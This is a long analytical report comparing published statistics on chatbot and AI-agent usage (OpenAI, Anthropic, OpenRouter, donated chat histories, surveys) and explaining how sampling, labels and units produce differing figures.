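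The different denominators account for much of the gap. The ChatGPT figure is a share of all messages, most of which are unrelated to work. Technical help made up 18 per cent of ChatGPT's work messages in July 2024 and just over 10 per cent a year later. Claude's 33 per cent is about two to three times those shares. The comparison is still imperfect. ChatGPT's share for programming alone was lower, because technical help also includes calculations and data analysis. But Anthropic's filter could let through a hobbyist's code or a student's exercise, which OpenAI's work label is meant to exclude.

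The measured share of programming also depends on the choice of label, even within one company. Computing tasks made up 35 per cent of Claude.ai conversations in February, but code and technical outputs made up only about a sixth of chat and Cowork conversations in the June report. The second sample is later and adds Cowork, so some of the difference may be real, but much of it probably comes from conversations that are part of a programmer's work but produce no code. When someone pastes in an error message and asks what it means, the task is computing but the output is an explanation. OpenAI's topic prompt would classify that conversation as programming, because its definition includes debugging and explaining programming concepts.

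Coding agents don't explain the difference between OpenAI's and Anthropic's chat figures, because both sets of figures leave out most coding-agent traffic. OpenAI excludes Codex. Anthropic groups Claude Code with the API in its March report and counts it separately from chat in its June report.

The remaining gap probably reflects a real difference between the users. About 30 per cent of the people in Anthropic's 2026 survey worked in computer and mathematical occupations, which employ 4 per cent of American workers. Only 12 per cent of the respondents whose answers Anthropic linked to their usage were women. By June 2025, slightly more than half of the active ChatGPT users whose first names suggested a gender had typically feminine names. The survey exaggerates the contrast, since Anthropic dropped infrequent users and had no control over who chose to answer. But there is similar evidence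 in Anthropic's logs. Among people who had joined Claude a year before the February sample, 38 per cent of conversations were about personal matters, compared with 44 per cent among the newest users, and Anthropic describes its early adopters as highly technical.

OpenAI has published the full text of its prompts, so Anthropic could test this more directly by running them on a sample of Claude conversations, which would remove the differences in labelling. Until the causes are separated, a safety engineer should not use one product's operational profile to test another. If test cases for ChatGPT were drawn in proportion to Claude's use, about a third of the effort would go to computing, and much of that effort would be wasted.

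### Two figures for the same month

OpenAI's own figures also differ from each other. The 2025 study reports that seeking information had reached 24 per cent of ChatGPT use by June 2025. Signals gives 18.3 per cent for the same month, although both used the same classifier prompts.

Sampling error is far too small to explain the 5.7-point gap. If the study's 1.1 million messages were spread evenly over its roughly 13 months, the sampling error on its June figure would be about 0.15 points. The noise that OpenAI adds to Signals for privacy is smaller still. The study averages over 28 days and Signals over calendar months, but for June 2025 the two periods overlap by 26 days.

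A more promising explanation is the way OpenAI drew the samples. The study took one message from each conversation, so long and short conversations counted equally. It reweighted the sample to match the number of messages sent each day, but long conversations still counted no more than short ones on the same day. In effect, the study measures shares of conversations, although it calls them shares of messages. Signals picks messages at random, so a conversation counts in proportion to its length. The methodology page for the first Signals release says that this difference results in "some variations in reported shares", but not how large they are or in which direction they go. Chatterji and colleagues no longer mention the difference on the page for version 3.0.

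It is possible to work out what the explanation would require. Assume that each conversation stays on one topic. Let p be a topic's share of conversations and q its share of messages. If conversations on the topic contain L messages on average and all others contain M, then

q/(1 − q) = p/(1 − p) × L/M.

For seeking information in June 2025, the left side is 0.183/0.817 = 0.224 and p/(1 − p) is 0.24/0.76 = 0.316. L/M must then be 0.71. In other words, conversations that sought information would have to be 29 per cent shorter than the rest. The same calculation for other published figures gives:

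| Topic and month | 2025 study | Signals | Required length compared with other conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeking information, July 2024 | 14% | 16.7% | 1.23 |
| Seeking information, June 2025 | 24% | 18.3% | 0.71 |
| Writing, July 2024 | 36% | 34.1% | 0.92 |
| Writing, June 2025 | 24% | 25.7% | 1.10 |

The June 2025 result is plausible, because looking up a fact often takes one message, while a letter may go through several drafts. The July 2024 figures are harder to explain, because the gap was reversed. For sampling to explain both, information-seeking conversations must have gone from 23 per cent longer than the rest to 29 per cent shorter within a year. That could have happened if many people began to use ChatGPT in place of a search engine and asked one quick question at a time. Chatterji and colleagues call the information-seeking category a very close substitute for web search,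 but they don't publish conversation lengths by topic, so the explanation remains unproven.

The rule on age is a second possible cause, because the study kept accounts with no declared age and Signals drops them, but it is very unlikely to be the main one. If those accounts sent a fifth of the study's messages and everyone else behaved as in Signals, the share of their messages that people with no declared age used to seek information would have had to rise from 3 per cent in July 2024 to 47 per cent in June 2025 to produce the study's figures. Even if they sent two-fifths of the messages, that share would have had to rise from 10 to 33 per cent, while everyone else's rose by less than two points.

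Later deletions may also contribute. OpenAI resampled the same months for Signals after more users had deleted conversations, closed accounts or opted out. Search Engine Journal notes that each update so far has revised earlier months. The removals would matter only if the removed conversations were very different from those that remained.

OpenAI could settle most of the question without reading any messages, by weighting each message in the Signals sample by one divided by the number of messages in its conversation. If the share for seeking information then rose from 18.3 to about 24 per cent for June 2025, and fell from 16.7 to about 14 per cent for July 2024, the sampling method would be the explanation.

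The answer also affects other figures in the 2025 study. Chatterji and colleagues estimated that people sent ChatGPT 716 million work messages a day in June 2025 by dividing an exact count of all messages according to the shares in their sample. If work conversations are longer than others, the true number was higher. Comparisons over time can also mislead. Someone who compared the study's 24 per cent for June 2025 with Signals' 20.2 per cent for September 2026 would conclude that people were using ChatGPT less as a source of information, but within Signals the share rose from 18.3 per cent.

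## What coding and agent traffic shows

The chat figures describe what people ask for, which is usually enough when the model only replies with text. In agentic use, the model uses tools to take a series of actions with little human input between steps, so one short message can start hours of work that the message doesn't describe.

Suppose someone tells a browser agent to unsubscribe them from every promotional mailing that arrives more than twice a month. A classifier would correctly file the request under email management. But the agent has to search the inbox, decide which mailings are promotional, follow links to dozens of websites and perhaps delete messages. If it mistakes a pharmacy's refill reminders for advertising, the harm comes from a step the user never mentioned. A chatbot without tools could only explain how to unsubscribe, and the user would still choose which mailings to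 cancel.

Published categories still mostly describe the user's request. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) sorts requests to Codex by the outcome the user wanted, not by the tools the agent used. That suits a study of which work people delegate, but a hazard analysis also needs the steps the agent took. Ordinary chat has the same problem to a lesser degree, because it uses tools less often. In the week before 11 June 2026, 21.9 per cent of ChatGPT turns used at least one external tool, compared with 60.3 per cent of Codex turns. A turn is one user message and everything the model does in response.

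A study's results also depend on which message it samples from a thread. Johnston and colleagues had a model estimate how long an experienced person would need for each Codex request. The first message in a thread was more than twice as likely as the fourth to ask for over an hour of human work. A study that picks one message at random from each thread will often get a small correction and miss the main job.

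### Claude Code

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code, from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A model sorted each session by its main purpose:

| Main purpose | Share of sessions |
|---|---|
| Fixing code | 26% |
| Writing new code | 25% |
| Operating software | 17% |
| Planning a change or exploring an existing system | 14% |
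| Analysing data or writing documents | 13% |
| Testing code or directing other agents | 5% |

Operating software includes deploying, configuring and monitoring it. Mistakes in this work can affect a live service immediately, whereas new code may still go through review before it runs. The share of sessions spent operating software rose from 14 per cent in October to 21 per cent in April.

The model also listed the meaningful decisions in each session and separated planning decisions, such as which approach to take, from execution decisions, such as which files to change and which commands to run. On average, people made about 70 per cent of the planning decisions and 20 per cent of the execution decisions. These percentages count a command that wipes a live database the same as the choice of a file to edit, so they don't show who made the dangerous decisions.

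A typical session had about four prompts, and Claude took about ten actions per prompt on average, or roughly 40 in all. Claude took about 16 actions per prompt when it made more than 80 per cent of the planning decisions, and about eight when the user made more than 80 per cent of the execution decisions.

Some sessions had much longer chains. About 2 per cent averaged more than 100 actions per prompt, and one in 2,300 averaged more than 500. If the 2 per cent had as many prompts as other sessions, they would account for at least

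0.02 × 100 / 10 = 20%

of all actions. A reviewer who sampled sessions at random would give these long chains a tenth of the attention they would get in a random sample of actions.

Anthropic checked some of the labels against automatic records, which showed code changes in more than 90 per cent of the sessions that the model had labelled as creating or modifying code. The split of decisions is harder to verify. Anthropic's classifiers agreed with a stronger model on the majority of sessions, which is a low standard, and Anthropic warns that sessions may be too long and complex for human labels to provide a definitive check.

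### Expertise and oversight

The same study rated each user's expertise in the task at hand. An accountant who has never used Python can count as an expert if they tell Claude exactly which accounting rules a script must enforce. Each prompt from a novice led to about five actions and 600 words of output, compared with 12 actions and 3,200 words for an expert.

Experts also got better results. Anthropic counted a session as a verified success if a model judged that the user had achieved their aim and the transcript contained hard evidence, such as passing tests. Novices reached this standard in 15 per cent of sessions, compared with 28 to 33 per cent for users rated intermediate or higher. A background in coding mattered less. In sessions that produced code, people in software occupations reached verified success 34 per cent of the time, compared with 29 per cent for everyone else.

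Part of the link between expertise and success may come from how Anthropic measured them. Expertise was rated partly by what users asked Claude to verify, and users who ask for tests are also more likely to leave a passing test in the transcript as evidence of success. But novices also did worse on a looser measure that doesn't require such evidence, reaching at least partial success in 77 per cent of sessions, compared with 91 to 92 per cent for intermediate and higher users. Expertise therefore probably does help, though both ratings came from the same transcripts.

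The longest chains of actions tend to come from people who are better able to check them, which is mildly reassuring, but it is less clear whether they do. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without approving individual actions in about 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions, that had risen to more than 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users.

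Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each action to monitoring the work and stepping in when needed. Monitoring is a sensible way to supervise code that the user can test and undo, but it gives less protection against irreversible actions, because the user may step in too late. Few turns leave much time to intervene. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, although by early January 2026 one in 1,000 lasted more than 45 minutes.

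Supervision is harder still when one person runs several agents. Johnston and colleagues found that 28.6 per cent of OpenAI's staff who used Codex ran five or more agents at once at some point in a week. This was much less common elsewhere, and 63.9 per cent of Codex users with individual accounts never ran two at once.

### The same output with less supervision

Anthropic's June 2026 report compares Claude Code with chat and Cowork. A model rated how much Claude decided for itself, from 1 (none) to 5 (extreme). The average was 0.37 points higher in Claude Code. About two thirds of the gap, or 0.25 points, arose because people delegated more in Claude Code even when asking for the same kind of output. The rest arose because they asked for a different mix of outputs, and apps and games leave more to Claude's judgement than translations do.

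The median chat or Cowork conversation that produced a blog post or article had 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session that produced one had a single human prompt. A table of uses would list both under the same heading, but the chat user had 13 chances to notice a false claim during the work, while the Claude Code user may have seen the text only when it was finished.

Opus, Anthropic's more capable model, served 54 per cent of Claude Code sessions, compared with 10 per cent of chat and Cowork conversations. When Anthropic compared only Sonnet conversations, the gap in autonomy was still 0.26 points. Anthropic concludes that the product probably matters more than the model. But people choose which product to open, and someone who wants to hand over a whole job may choose Claude Code for that reason. The comparison can't show how much autonomy the same person would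 grant if they used the other product.

### Agents outside software

Coding agent traffic is a poor guide to what people delegate in a web browser. In *The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents*, Yang, Yonack and colleagues (2025) studied Comet, a browser with a built-in agent from the AI search company Perplexity. They classified all the agent requests of 100,000 randomly chosen users between 9 July and 22 October 2025. Productivity made up 36 per cent of requests, learning 21 per cent, media 16 per cent and shopping 10 per cent. Programming, a subtopic of productivity, made up at most 5 per cent. Personal use accounted for 55 per cent of requests, but the sample excluded business customers.

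Yang and colleagues also recorded the websites where the agent worked. Five sites accounted for 97 per cent of requests about music but only 28 per cent of requests about managing accounts, such as logging in or changing settings. A tester who used only five sites would therefore miss 72 per cent of account management requests.

Their categories usefully separate searching for a product, putting it in the cart and buying it. But they describe what the user expected the agent to do, so for a request labelled as a purchase, the agent may have bought the wrong item or nothing at all. They also can't show whether a person approved the payment. According to *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), ChatGPT Agent asks for approval before sensitive operations, whereas Comet continues on its own once started, so the same purchase request can carry different risks in the two products.

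Businesses build their own agents on developers' APIs. Anthropic's January 2026 report found that computing tasks made up 46 per cent of its API records in November 2025, compared with 34 per cent of Claude.ai conversations. The ten most common tasks accounted for 32 per cent of API records and 24 per cent of conversations. Office and administrative work, such as processing documents and managing email, reached 13 per cent of API records. Most of the API use was automated. When software writes the prompts, there may be no user whose intention a study could classify.

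### Counting tool calls

A study can avoid the mismatch between prompts and actions by counting actions directly. For its study of agent autonomy, Anthropic drew 998,481 tool calls at random from its public API. A tool call is a model's request to use a tool, such as running a command or sending a message. Claude rated each call in context. Nearly half the calls concerned software engineering. About 80 per cent came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73 per cent appeared to have a person involved in some way. Actions that appeared irreversible, such as emailing a customer, made up 0.8 per cent.

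The figure for human involvement is probably too high. Anthropic found in its checks that Claude sometimes wrongly classified calls as involving a human, for instance when an agent was analysing a message a person had written. Human involvement was lower for complex goals (67 per cent of calls) than for the simplest ones (87 per cent).

The 0.8 per cent sounds small, but it says little about how many jobs include an irreversible step. Suppose each job takes 40 tool calls, about the number of actions in a typical Claude Code session. If every irreversible call fell in a different job, then

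40 × 0.8% = 32%

of jobs would include one. If the calls were independent of each other, the figure would be 1 − 0.992⁴⁰, or about 27 per cent. If some jobs consisted entirely of irreversible calls and the rest had none, it would be only 0.8 per cent. Anthropic can't narrow this range because it has no reliable way to link separate API calls into one job. It can link them in Claude Code, so it could publish the share of those sessions with at least one irreversible action.

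Anthropic also grouped similar calls and averaged their risk scores on a 1-to-10 scale. Most groups scored low. The riskiest examples included planting backdoors to steal API keys (6.0), moving containers of metallic sodium in a laboratory (4.8) and retrieving patients' medical records (4.4). Many of the riskiest calls may not have been real uses. Anthropic believes many of the apparent data thefts were security tests, and it can't tell whether the financial trades Claude ordered ever took place. As in its chat studies, Anthropic left out groups below a minimum size, so uses by only a few customers don't appear.

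### Users, conversations and tokens

Token counts make agents look far more important than counts of people do. Johnston and colleagues give both for people who used ChatGPT or Codex in the 28 days to 11 June 2026:

| Group | Share of users who used Codex | Codex's share of output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Individual accounts | under 1% | 16.5% |
| Organisations | 17.3% | 63.3% |
| OpenAI's staff | almost all | 99.8% |

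Among individual accounts, the average Codex user generated at least 20 times as many tokens in Codex as the average ChatGPT user did in ChatGPT. In organisations, the ratio was about ten.

A share of tokens can be calculated in two ways. For engineers in outside organisations, Codex's share was 26.8 per cent when Johnston and colleagues averaged each person's share, but 88.3 per cent when they pooled everyone's tokens. If one engineer generates 1,000 tokens, all in ChatGPT, and another generates 99,000, all in Codex, then Codex's average share is 50 per cent and its pooled share is 99 per cent. The average better reflects how the typical engineer works, while the pooled share better reflects where the computing goes.

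People also use the products for different things. In OpenAI's *Enterprise signals*, which draws on more than 10 million messages from business customers, writing was the most common use of ChatGPT. Two categories, coding and operating systems or agents, together made up nearly 75 per cent of messages to agents. Job titles don't predict these uses well. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that engineering and coding made up more than a quarter of Codex use by staff in business functions, measured in output tokens.

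The unit matters within one product too. Explanations made up 17 per cent of chat and Cowork conversations in Anthropic's June report, but they were typically short. If each used a fifth of the median number of tokens and every other conversation used the median, explanations would account for

(0.17 × 0.2) / (0.17 × 0.2 + 0.83) = 3.9%

of tokens. The true figure is probably lower, because a few very long conversations push the average above the median. A small share of tokens needn't mean little value, because, as OpenAI notes, a short response can be highly valuable while a long one adds little.

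### OpenRouter and open-weight models

OpenRouter passes customers' requests to hundreds of models from more than 60 providers, so its data cover traffic that no single developer sees. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than 100 trillion tokens of this traffic. By late 2025, programming accounted for more than half of all tokens. Programming and technology together made up over 80 per cent of Claude's tokens on OpenRouter, far above the computing share of conversations on Claude.ai. The two shares use different categories and cover different customers. OpenRouter's is also a share of tokens rather than conversations, which gives coding more weight because coding requests are unusually long.

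About a third of the tokens on OpenRouter went to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Role-play made up about 52 per cent of those tokens and programming 15 to 20 per cent. Open-weight role-play was therefore about a sixth of all OpenRouter traffic. Aubakirova and colleagues suggest that people choose these models for role-play partly because they often have fewer content filters. This matters for safety because a study of ChatGPT or Claude would miss people who left to avoid the filters.

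The 52 per cent doesn't mean that half of the people who use open-weight models seek a relationship with them. Nearly 60 per cent of role-play tokens across all models carried a label for role-playing games, and about 15 per cent carried one for adult content. Token counts also inflate long conversations, because an application usually sends the whole conversation back to the model with each new message. If each exchange adds 200 tokens, a conversation of 100 exchanges uses

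200 × (1 + 2 + … + 100) = 1,010,000 tokens,

while 100 separate questions of the same length use only 20,000. A few people with very long role-plays could therefore outweigh many others who ask single questions.

The labels also have weaknesses. OpenRouter classified about 0.25 per cent of prompts, all from customers who had agreed to this in return for a discount. Its classifier read at most the first 1,000 characters, or roughly 250 tokens of English, while programming requests routinely exceed 20,000 tokens. An agent's request often opens with standing instructions from its developer, so the label may describe those instructions rather than the current task. Aubakirova and colleagues also excluded requests that fitted no main category from most of their analyses, so role-play's share of all open-weight tokens may be lower than 52 per cent.

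### Missing traffic and missing details

When people run a model on their own computers, neither its developer nor OpenRouter sees what they do. Aubakirova and colleagues point out that small models are the ones people most often run themselves, so their falling share on OpenRouter may not reflect a fall in overall use. OpenRouter's figures also aren't necessarily representative of how people use local models, because those who set one up may want more privacy, lower costs or fewer restrictions than OpenRouter's customers do, and each motive could produce a different mix of uses.

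Much business traffic is also missing. The Claude Code study excludes sessions run through other companies' programming tools and sessions that run from a single prompt with no follow-up. Many of the single-prompt sessions come from automated programs, and Anthropic calls such non-interactive use "a substantial share of activity". Model developers also agree not to retain some business customers' data, which rules out later analysis. The published figures are therefore weakest for automated work in which the agent may be running unwatched.

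Developers rarely publish what an agent had permission to do or which systems it changed, even for the traffic they analyse. An agent that can only read a customer database poses a different risk from one that can also delete records, even if both receive the same request. Anthropic's 80 per cent figure for safeguards combines restricted permissions with human approval, and Claude inferred both from context. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 tools that connect agents to other software, notes that there is little evidence on which environments agents access and whether those environments are constrained. A catalogue of tools can help show what agents could do, but not which permissions each business grants.

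The businesses that deploy agents hold much of this information. A hospital that builds an agent on Claude knows whether a tool call opened a real patient's record or a test file, whether the agent could change it, and whether a nurse checked the result. Anthropic sees the call and the surrounding text, but may have no record of the nurse's check if it happened in the hospital's own software.

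## Public chat logs, donated histories and surveys

Outside researchers can collect conversations from the people who had them, or survey people about their use, instead of relying on developers' totals. If they collect conversations, they can read the transcripts and sort them in new ways. But people have to agree to take part, and those who agree may use chatbots differently from those who don't.

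### Public collections

WildChat's creators offer free access to chatbots built on OpenAI's models, and in return users let them record and publish the conversations. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (Ma, Gero and colleagues, 2026) reports that the largest release runs from 9 April 2023 to 31 July 2025 and gives the country, language and model for each conversation. The offer probably appeals most to people who want free access and have little to hide. One public version also leaves out conversations that a filter flagged as toxic, so counts of misuse in it will be too low.

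LMSYS-Chat-1M comes from a public demonstration of the model Vicuna and from Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare models. Some visitors probably type riddles to test a model rather than questions they need answered. Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *ThoughtTrace* that more than 60 per cent of conversations in both WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M consist of one question and one reply. Their own participants exchanged a median of eight messages, but that isn't a natural length either, because the researchers gave them ten-minute slots and asked them to write down their thoughts as they went.

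ShareChat contains conversations with ChatGPT, Perplexity, Grok, Gemini and Claude that users shared through public links and the researchers could find. If people asked twice as many medical questions as they requested comic poems, but were 100 times as likely to share a poem, the collection would contain 50 poems for every medical question. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which draws on ShareChat and other public collections, does not use them to estimate how many AI users discuss politics.

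### How different the collections are

To measure these differences, Suh and Chang (2026), in *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling*, trained a classifier to predict which collection a conversation came from. They used two releases of WildChat; LMSYS-Chat-1M; a later set from Chatbot Arena; ShareChat; ShareGPT, an older collection of shared ChatGPT histories; and HH-RLHF, for which Anthropic had crowdworkers talk to a model. They kept only English conversations, removed duplicates and marks that could reveal the source, such as name placeholders, and hid the models' replies from the classifier. They trained it on 40,000 conversations from each collection and tested it on 7,000 new ones from each.

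It identified the right source 53.3 per cent of the time, compared with 14.3 per cent for guessing. It correctly classified 86 per cent of the HH-RLHF conversations but only 25.7 per cent of those from the larger WildChat release, which it most often misclassified as coming from the smaller WildChat release. HH-RLHF is a poor example of ordinary use because the crowdworkers were following instructions, but accuracy among the other six collections was still 50.2 per cent.

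Conversation length explains little of this. In a test with WildChat, LMSYS-Chat-1M and ShareChat, the classifier was right 72.5 per cent of the time, and 68.8 per cent when given only the user's first message. When given only the number of turns and words in each conversation, it was right 38.8 per cent of the time, not much better than guessing (33.3 per cent).

Suh and Chang then asked how much of the difference a usage study would notice. They had a model label conversations by what the user was trying to do, the subject, and how later messages related to earlier ones. For each pair of collections, they selected equally large subsets with matching shares for all these categories, and with matching lengths. They trained new classifiers on the matched subsets:

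| Pair | Accuracy before matching | Accuracy after matching | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M | 78.7% | 74.9% | 3.8 |
| WildChat and ShareGPT | 86.2% | 83.2% | 3.0 |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M and ShareGPT | 83.4% | 77.4% | 6.0 |

Guessing would score 50 per cent, so matching removed only 8 to 18 per cent of the classifier's advantage over guessing.

A usage study with these categories would publish practically the same table for both matched subsets. But if a classifier is right with probability a on two equally large sets, the share of conversations that it assigns to the first set differs between them by 2a − 1. For the matched WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M subsets, that is

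2 × 0.749 − 1 = 0.498,

or about 50 percentage points. The classifier has therefore found some property, or mixture of properties, that is far more common in one subset than in the other and that the categories miss.

That property could be harmless, such as a habit of phrasing or mentions of that month's news. It could also matter for safety, for instance if only one service's users describe their symptoms in detail. The accuracy figures don't show which is the case. Suh and Chang also matched each set of categories separately, so two subsets could have the same share of health conversations and of editing, even if only one contains people editing letters to their doctors.

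The choice of collection can also change test results. Suh and Chang trained models to imitate the users of each collection, then had these simulated users bring the same 100 maths problems to two assistants. One assistant, Qwen2.5-14B, solved 9.6 per cent of the problems with simulated WildChat users and 26.8 per cent with simulated ShareChat users. A smaller assistant did about as well as Qwen with the WildChat users (10.0 per cent) but much worse with the ShareGPT users (14.4 per cent, compared with 24.8 for Qwen). A developer who tested a model's safety with simulated users from one collection could easily attribute to the model behaviour that was peculiar to that collection.

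No single collection can therefore be assumed to represent typical use. Suh and Chang don't identify the most typical one, and they had no developer's logs to compare the collections with. They also can't separate the effect of recruitment from the effects of the period or the models available. They recommend testing findings on several collections, which is good advice, but such tests won't reveal a bias that all the collections share.

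### Donated histories

Donated histories come from the ordinary product, so they are better evidence of everyday use than conversations on a research site. Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* draws on an opt-in panel of 73,852 people in the United States. Its published figures cover the panel's 65,689 adults and 3.4 million ChatGPT conversations from July 2025 to June 2026. A model classified each conversation under one of 28 main subjects, based on the user's side of the conversation.

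Because the researchers know something about the panelists, they can also compare what different groups ask about. Mothers asked about a child's health 2.6 times as often as fathers did. The transcripts also show how people respond to answers. Users asked for evidence in 0.22 per cent of political conversations and brought in an outside source in 0.36 per cent. Some may have checked answers elsewhere, but logs will seldom show a user challenging a false answer.

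Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How People Use ChatGPT: Conversation-Level Evidence from India, Nigeria, Brazil, and Pakistan*, recruited 1,252 people through Clickworker, a site for small paid online jobs, and paid them to upload their complete ChatGPT histories. A program on the participants' own computers removed names and contact details before the upload. The 202,590 conversations run from December 2022 to February 2026. About two in three participants are men, and many are college students. Their median age ranges from 24 in Pakistan to 32 in Brazil. Karnam and colleagues (2026), in *Bowling with ChatGPT*, collected histories from people who had used their right under European data protection law to obtain their own data.

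Measure Protocol, a consumer research company, pays people in the United States to share their chat histories. Wang, Bilal and Zaman (2026), in *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand*, used ChatGPT and Gemini histories from 2,626 of these people. They split sessions of more than ten prompts wherever the wording suggested a new topic, so a conversation in their data may be only part of a chat.

A fourth panel belongs to Verso, which offers a free tool that analyses a person's ChatGPT history. Verso's terms allow it to license the conversations, without names, to researchers and businesses. SparkToro, a company that sells audience research software, analysed 41,961 conversations from 12,321 of the tool's users between January and October 2026. According to Search Engine Journal, they tend to be younger and poorer than the US population, and more of them are women.

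All these panels lack people who think their chats are too private to share, and there may be many such people. In a survey of 300 US ChatGPT users by Tran, Lu and colleagues, 82 per cent rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive, a higher share than for email. Nearly half said they had discussed health with ChatGPT.

The three US panels also differ enormously in how much their members use chatbots:

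| Panel | People | Conversations | Months | Conversations per person per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measure Protocol | 2,626 | about 395,000 | 4 | 38 |
| Rutgers | 65,689 | 3.4 million | 12 | 4.3 |
| Verso | 12,321 | 41,961 | 10 | 0.3 |

Splitting long sessions inflates the first figure, but the gap is similar when counted in prompts. Measure Protocol's members sent about 105 prompts a month each. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users in mid-2025, who sent 2.5 billion messages a day, or about 107 a month each. By this rough comparison, Measure Protocol's panel is close to the average. Verso's members sent about one prompt a month, so either they are very light users or Verso misses most of their use. Most were recorded on phones, which suggests the panel misses at least some of their use on computers.

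### Surveys

A survey that represents the whole population can include people who would never donate a history and people who don't use chatbots. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 3,488 US adults in June 2026 and found that 51 per cent use AI chatbots, up from 49 per cent in February. No developer can calculate the share of adults who use chatbots from its own logs, because many people use several products and some have more than one account.

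A small change in a survey question's wording can distort a trend. Pew asked "Have you ever used" a chatbot in 2024 and "Do you ever use" one in 2026. Someone who tried ChatGPT once and gave up would answer yes to the first question and no to the second. Guskin and Schreier (2026) nevertheless reported the results as a single trend in *Americans are increasingly using AI bots*, from 33 per cent in 2024 to 49 per cent in 2026. The real rise in current use was probably larger, because the 33 per cent included people who had already stopped.

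Estimates of how many people seek health advice from AI vary even more. Fortune (2026) reported an OpenAI survey in which three in five Americans said they had recently used AI tools for health, a larger share than used chatbots for any purpose in Pew's surveys. "AI tools" may include the AI summaries in search engines, which Pew's question about chatbots would miss. In June 2025, Verasight's *Half of Americans didn't turn to large language models for health questions* put the figure at 49 per cent over the past year, but 20 per cent had done so only once or twice, leaving 29 per cent who did so at least monthly. The 29 per cent is the better starting point for estimating how many people could receive bad medical advice in a given month.

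Anthropic linked about 9,700 survey responses to respondents' use of Claude between mid-May and early June 2026. It invited a random sample of users, sampled up to 20 sessions from each person who answered, and excluded anyone with fewer than five sessions. The cap stops heavy users from dominating the results, but it makes individual profiles noisy. If half of someone's sessions are for work, an estimate of that share from five random sessions will typically be off by about 22 percentage points, and an estimate from 20 by about 11.

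Linking survey responses to usage logs shows that tasks are a poor guide to users' occupations. Managers made up 23 per cent of respondents, but management tasks made up 4 per cent of sessions. Managers evidently use Claude for writing, analysis or code, which a classifier assigns to other occupations. The share of sessions run in Claude Code was 6.3 percentage points lower for women than for men in similar occupations. Anthropic couldn't have learned this from unlinked logs without guessing users' gender.

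Respondents also said that AI could do more of their work than Anthropic's logs show Claude doing in their occupations. Both measures could be right, because the survey asked what AI could do, the logs show what people had Claude do, and the respondents use AI more than most people in their occupations.

### Health in the panels and in OpenAI's data

Health and medicine is the largest of Rutgers' 28 subjects, ahead of work and making images. Signals has no separate figure for health. In OpenAI's 2025 study, Chatterji and colleagues put health, fitness, beauty and self-care together at about 5.7 per cent of messages, while Becker's Hospital Review's *40 million Americans use ChatGPT for healthcare* gives a figure for healthcare from another OpenAI report. The estimates differ in almost every respect:

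| Source | Share | Unit of count | People | What counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rutgers, main subject | 10.2% | Conversation | US panel | Mainly health and medicine |
| Rutgers, broader definition | 22% | Conversation | US panel | Any kind of health conversation, including emotional support |
| Measure Protocol panel | 10.5% | Conversation, split by topic | US panel | A classifier's "health" label plus a recognised health term |
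| Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, India | 10.1% | Conversation | Clickworker users | Clusters on health |
| Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, Brazil | 17.3% | Conversation | Clickworker users | Clusters on health |
| OpenAI | over 5% | Message | All ChatGPT users | Related to healthcare |

The two Rutgers figures come from the same project and panel, so the difference between them must come from the definition. Emotional support makes up a fifth of the broader category, or 4.4 points. Without it, the share would still be 17.6 per cent, probably because many conversations touch on health without being mainly about it.

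Rutgers' main-subject figure and Measure Protocol's agree that about a tenth of US chatbot conversations concern health. This is fairly good evidence because the two panels were recruited separately and their members use chatbots at very different rates. The agreement could still be partly luck, because the studies define both health and conversations differently.

OpenAI's figure is about half as large. The unit of count alone could explain this only if health conversations were less than half as long as others, since

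(0.05/0.95) / (0.102/0.898) = 0.46.

That is possible, but OpenAI's figure also covers the whole world, and the difference between India and Brazil suggests that countries vary widely. "Healthcare" may also be a narrower category than "health and medicine". Rutgers could test the first explanation by publishing the average length of its health conversations.

Rutgers sorts conversations by subject, whereas some of OpenAI's categories, such as writing, describe the kind of help. A letter contesting a hospital bill could count as health under Rutgers' system and writing under OpenAI's. This can't explain much of the gap, because users asked ChatGPT to write or produce something in only 6 per cent of Rutgers' health conversations, or about 0.6 per cent of all conversations.

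### The Verso panel and Signals

SparkToro compared its panel with OpenAI's Signals figures for September 2026. Images and visual design was the panel's largest category, at 17.6 per cent of conversations. Writing made up 12.7 per cent of conversations in the panel and 21.4 per cent of messages in Signals. SparkToro's chief executive, Rand Fishkin, suggested that OpenAI's figures include API requests, but Search Engine Journal points out that Signals excludes them.

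Age, sex and income are unlikely to explain the gap. When SparkToro weighted the panel to match the US census, no category moved by more than 1.4 percentage points, while the gap for writing is 8.7 points. Counting messages rather than conversations probably explains only a little of the gap. OpenAI's two samples for June 2025 implied that writing conversations were 10 per cent longer than others. If that still held, the Signals figure would correspond to about 19.8 per cent of conversations.

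A more likely cause is that Signals reflects heavy users, who are missing from the panel. SparkToro removed the 131 heaviest users, who averaged more than 33 prompts per active month. They were about 1 per cent of the panel but had sent 21 per cent of its prompts. If the average ChatGPT user sends 107 messages a month, people who send 33 or fewer can account for at most 31 per cent of all messages. Most messages in Signals therefore probably come from people who use ChatGPT more than anyone left in the panel. SparkToro could test this by publishing the shares for the 131 people it removed.

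Results also depend on the category scheme. SparkToro, for example, sorted requests to create something by the type of output. Definitions also affect the figures for shopping. SparkToro found an intention to buy in 6.9 per cent of conversations, while Measure Protocol (2025) found "commercial intent" in 21.6 per cent. Two-thirds of Measure Protocol's figure comes from weaker signals, such as researching a brand. Its high-intent group was 7.1 per cent, close to SparkToro's total, but a third of that group concerned business finance, which SparkToro may not have counted as shopping.

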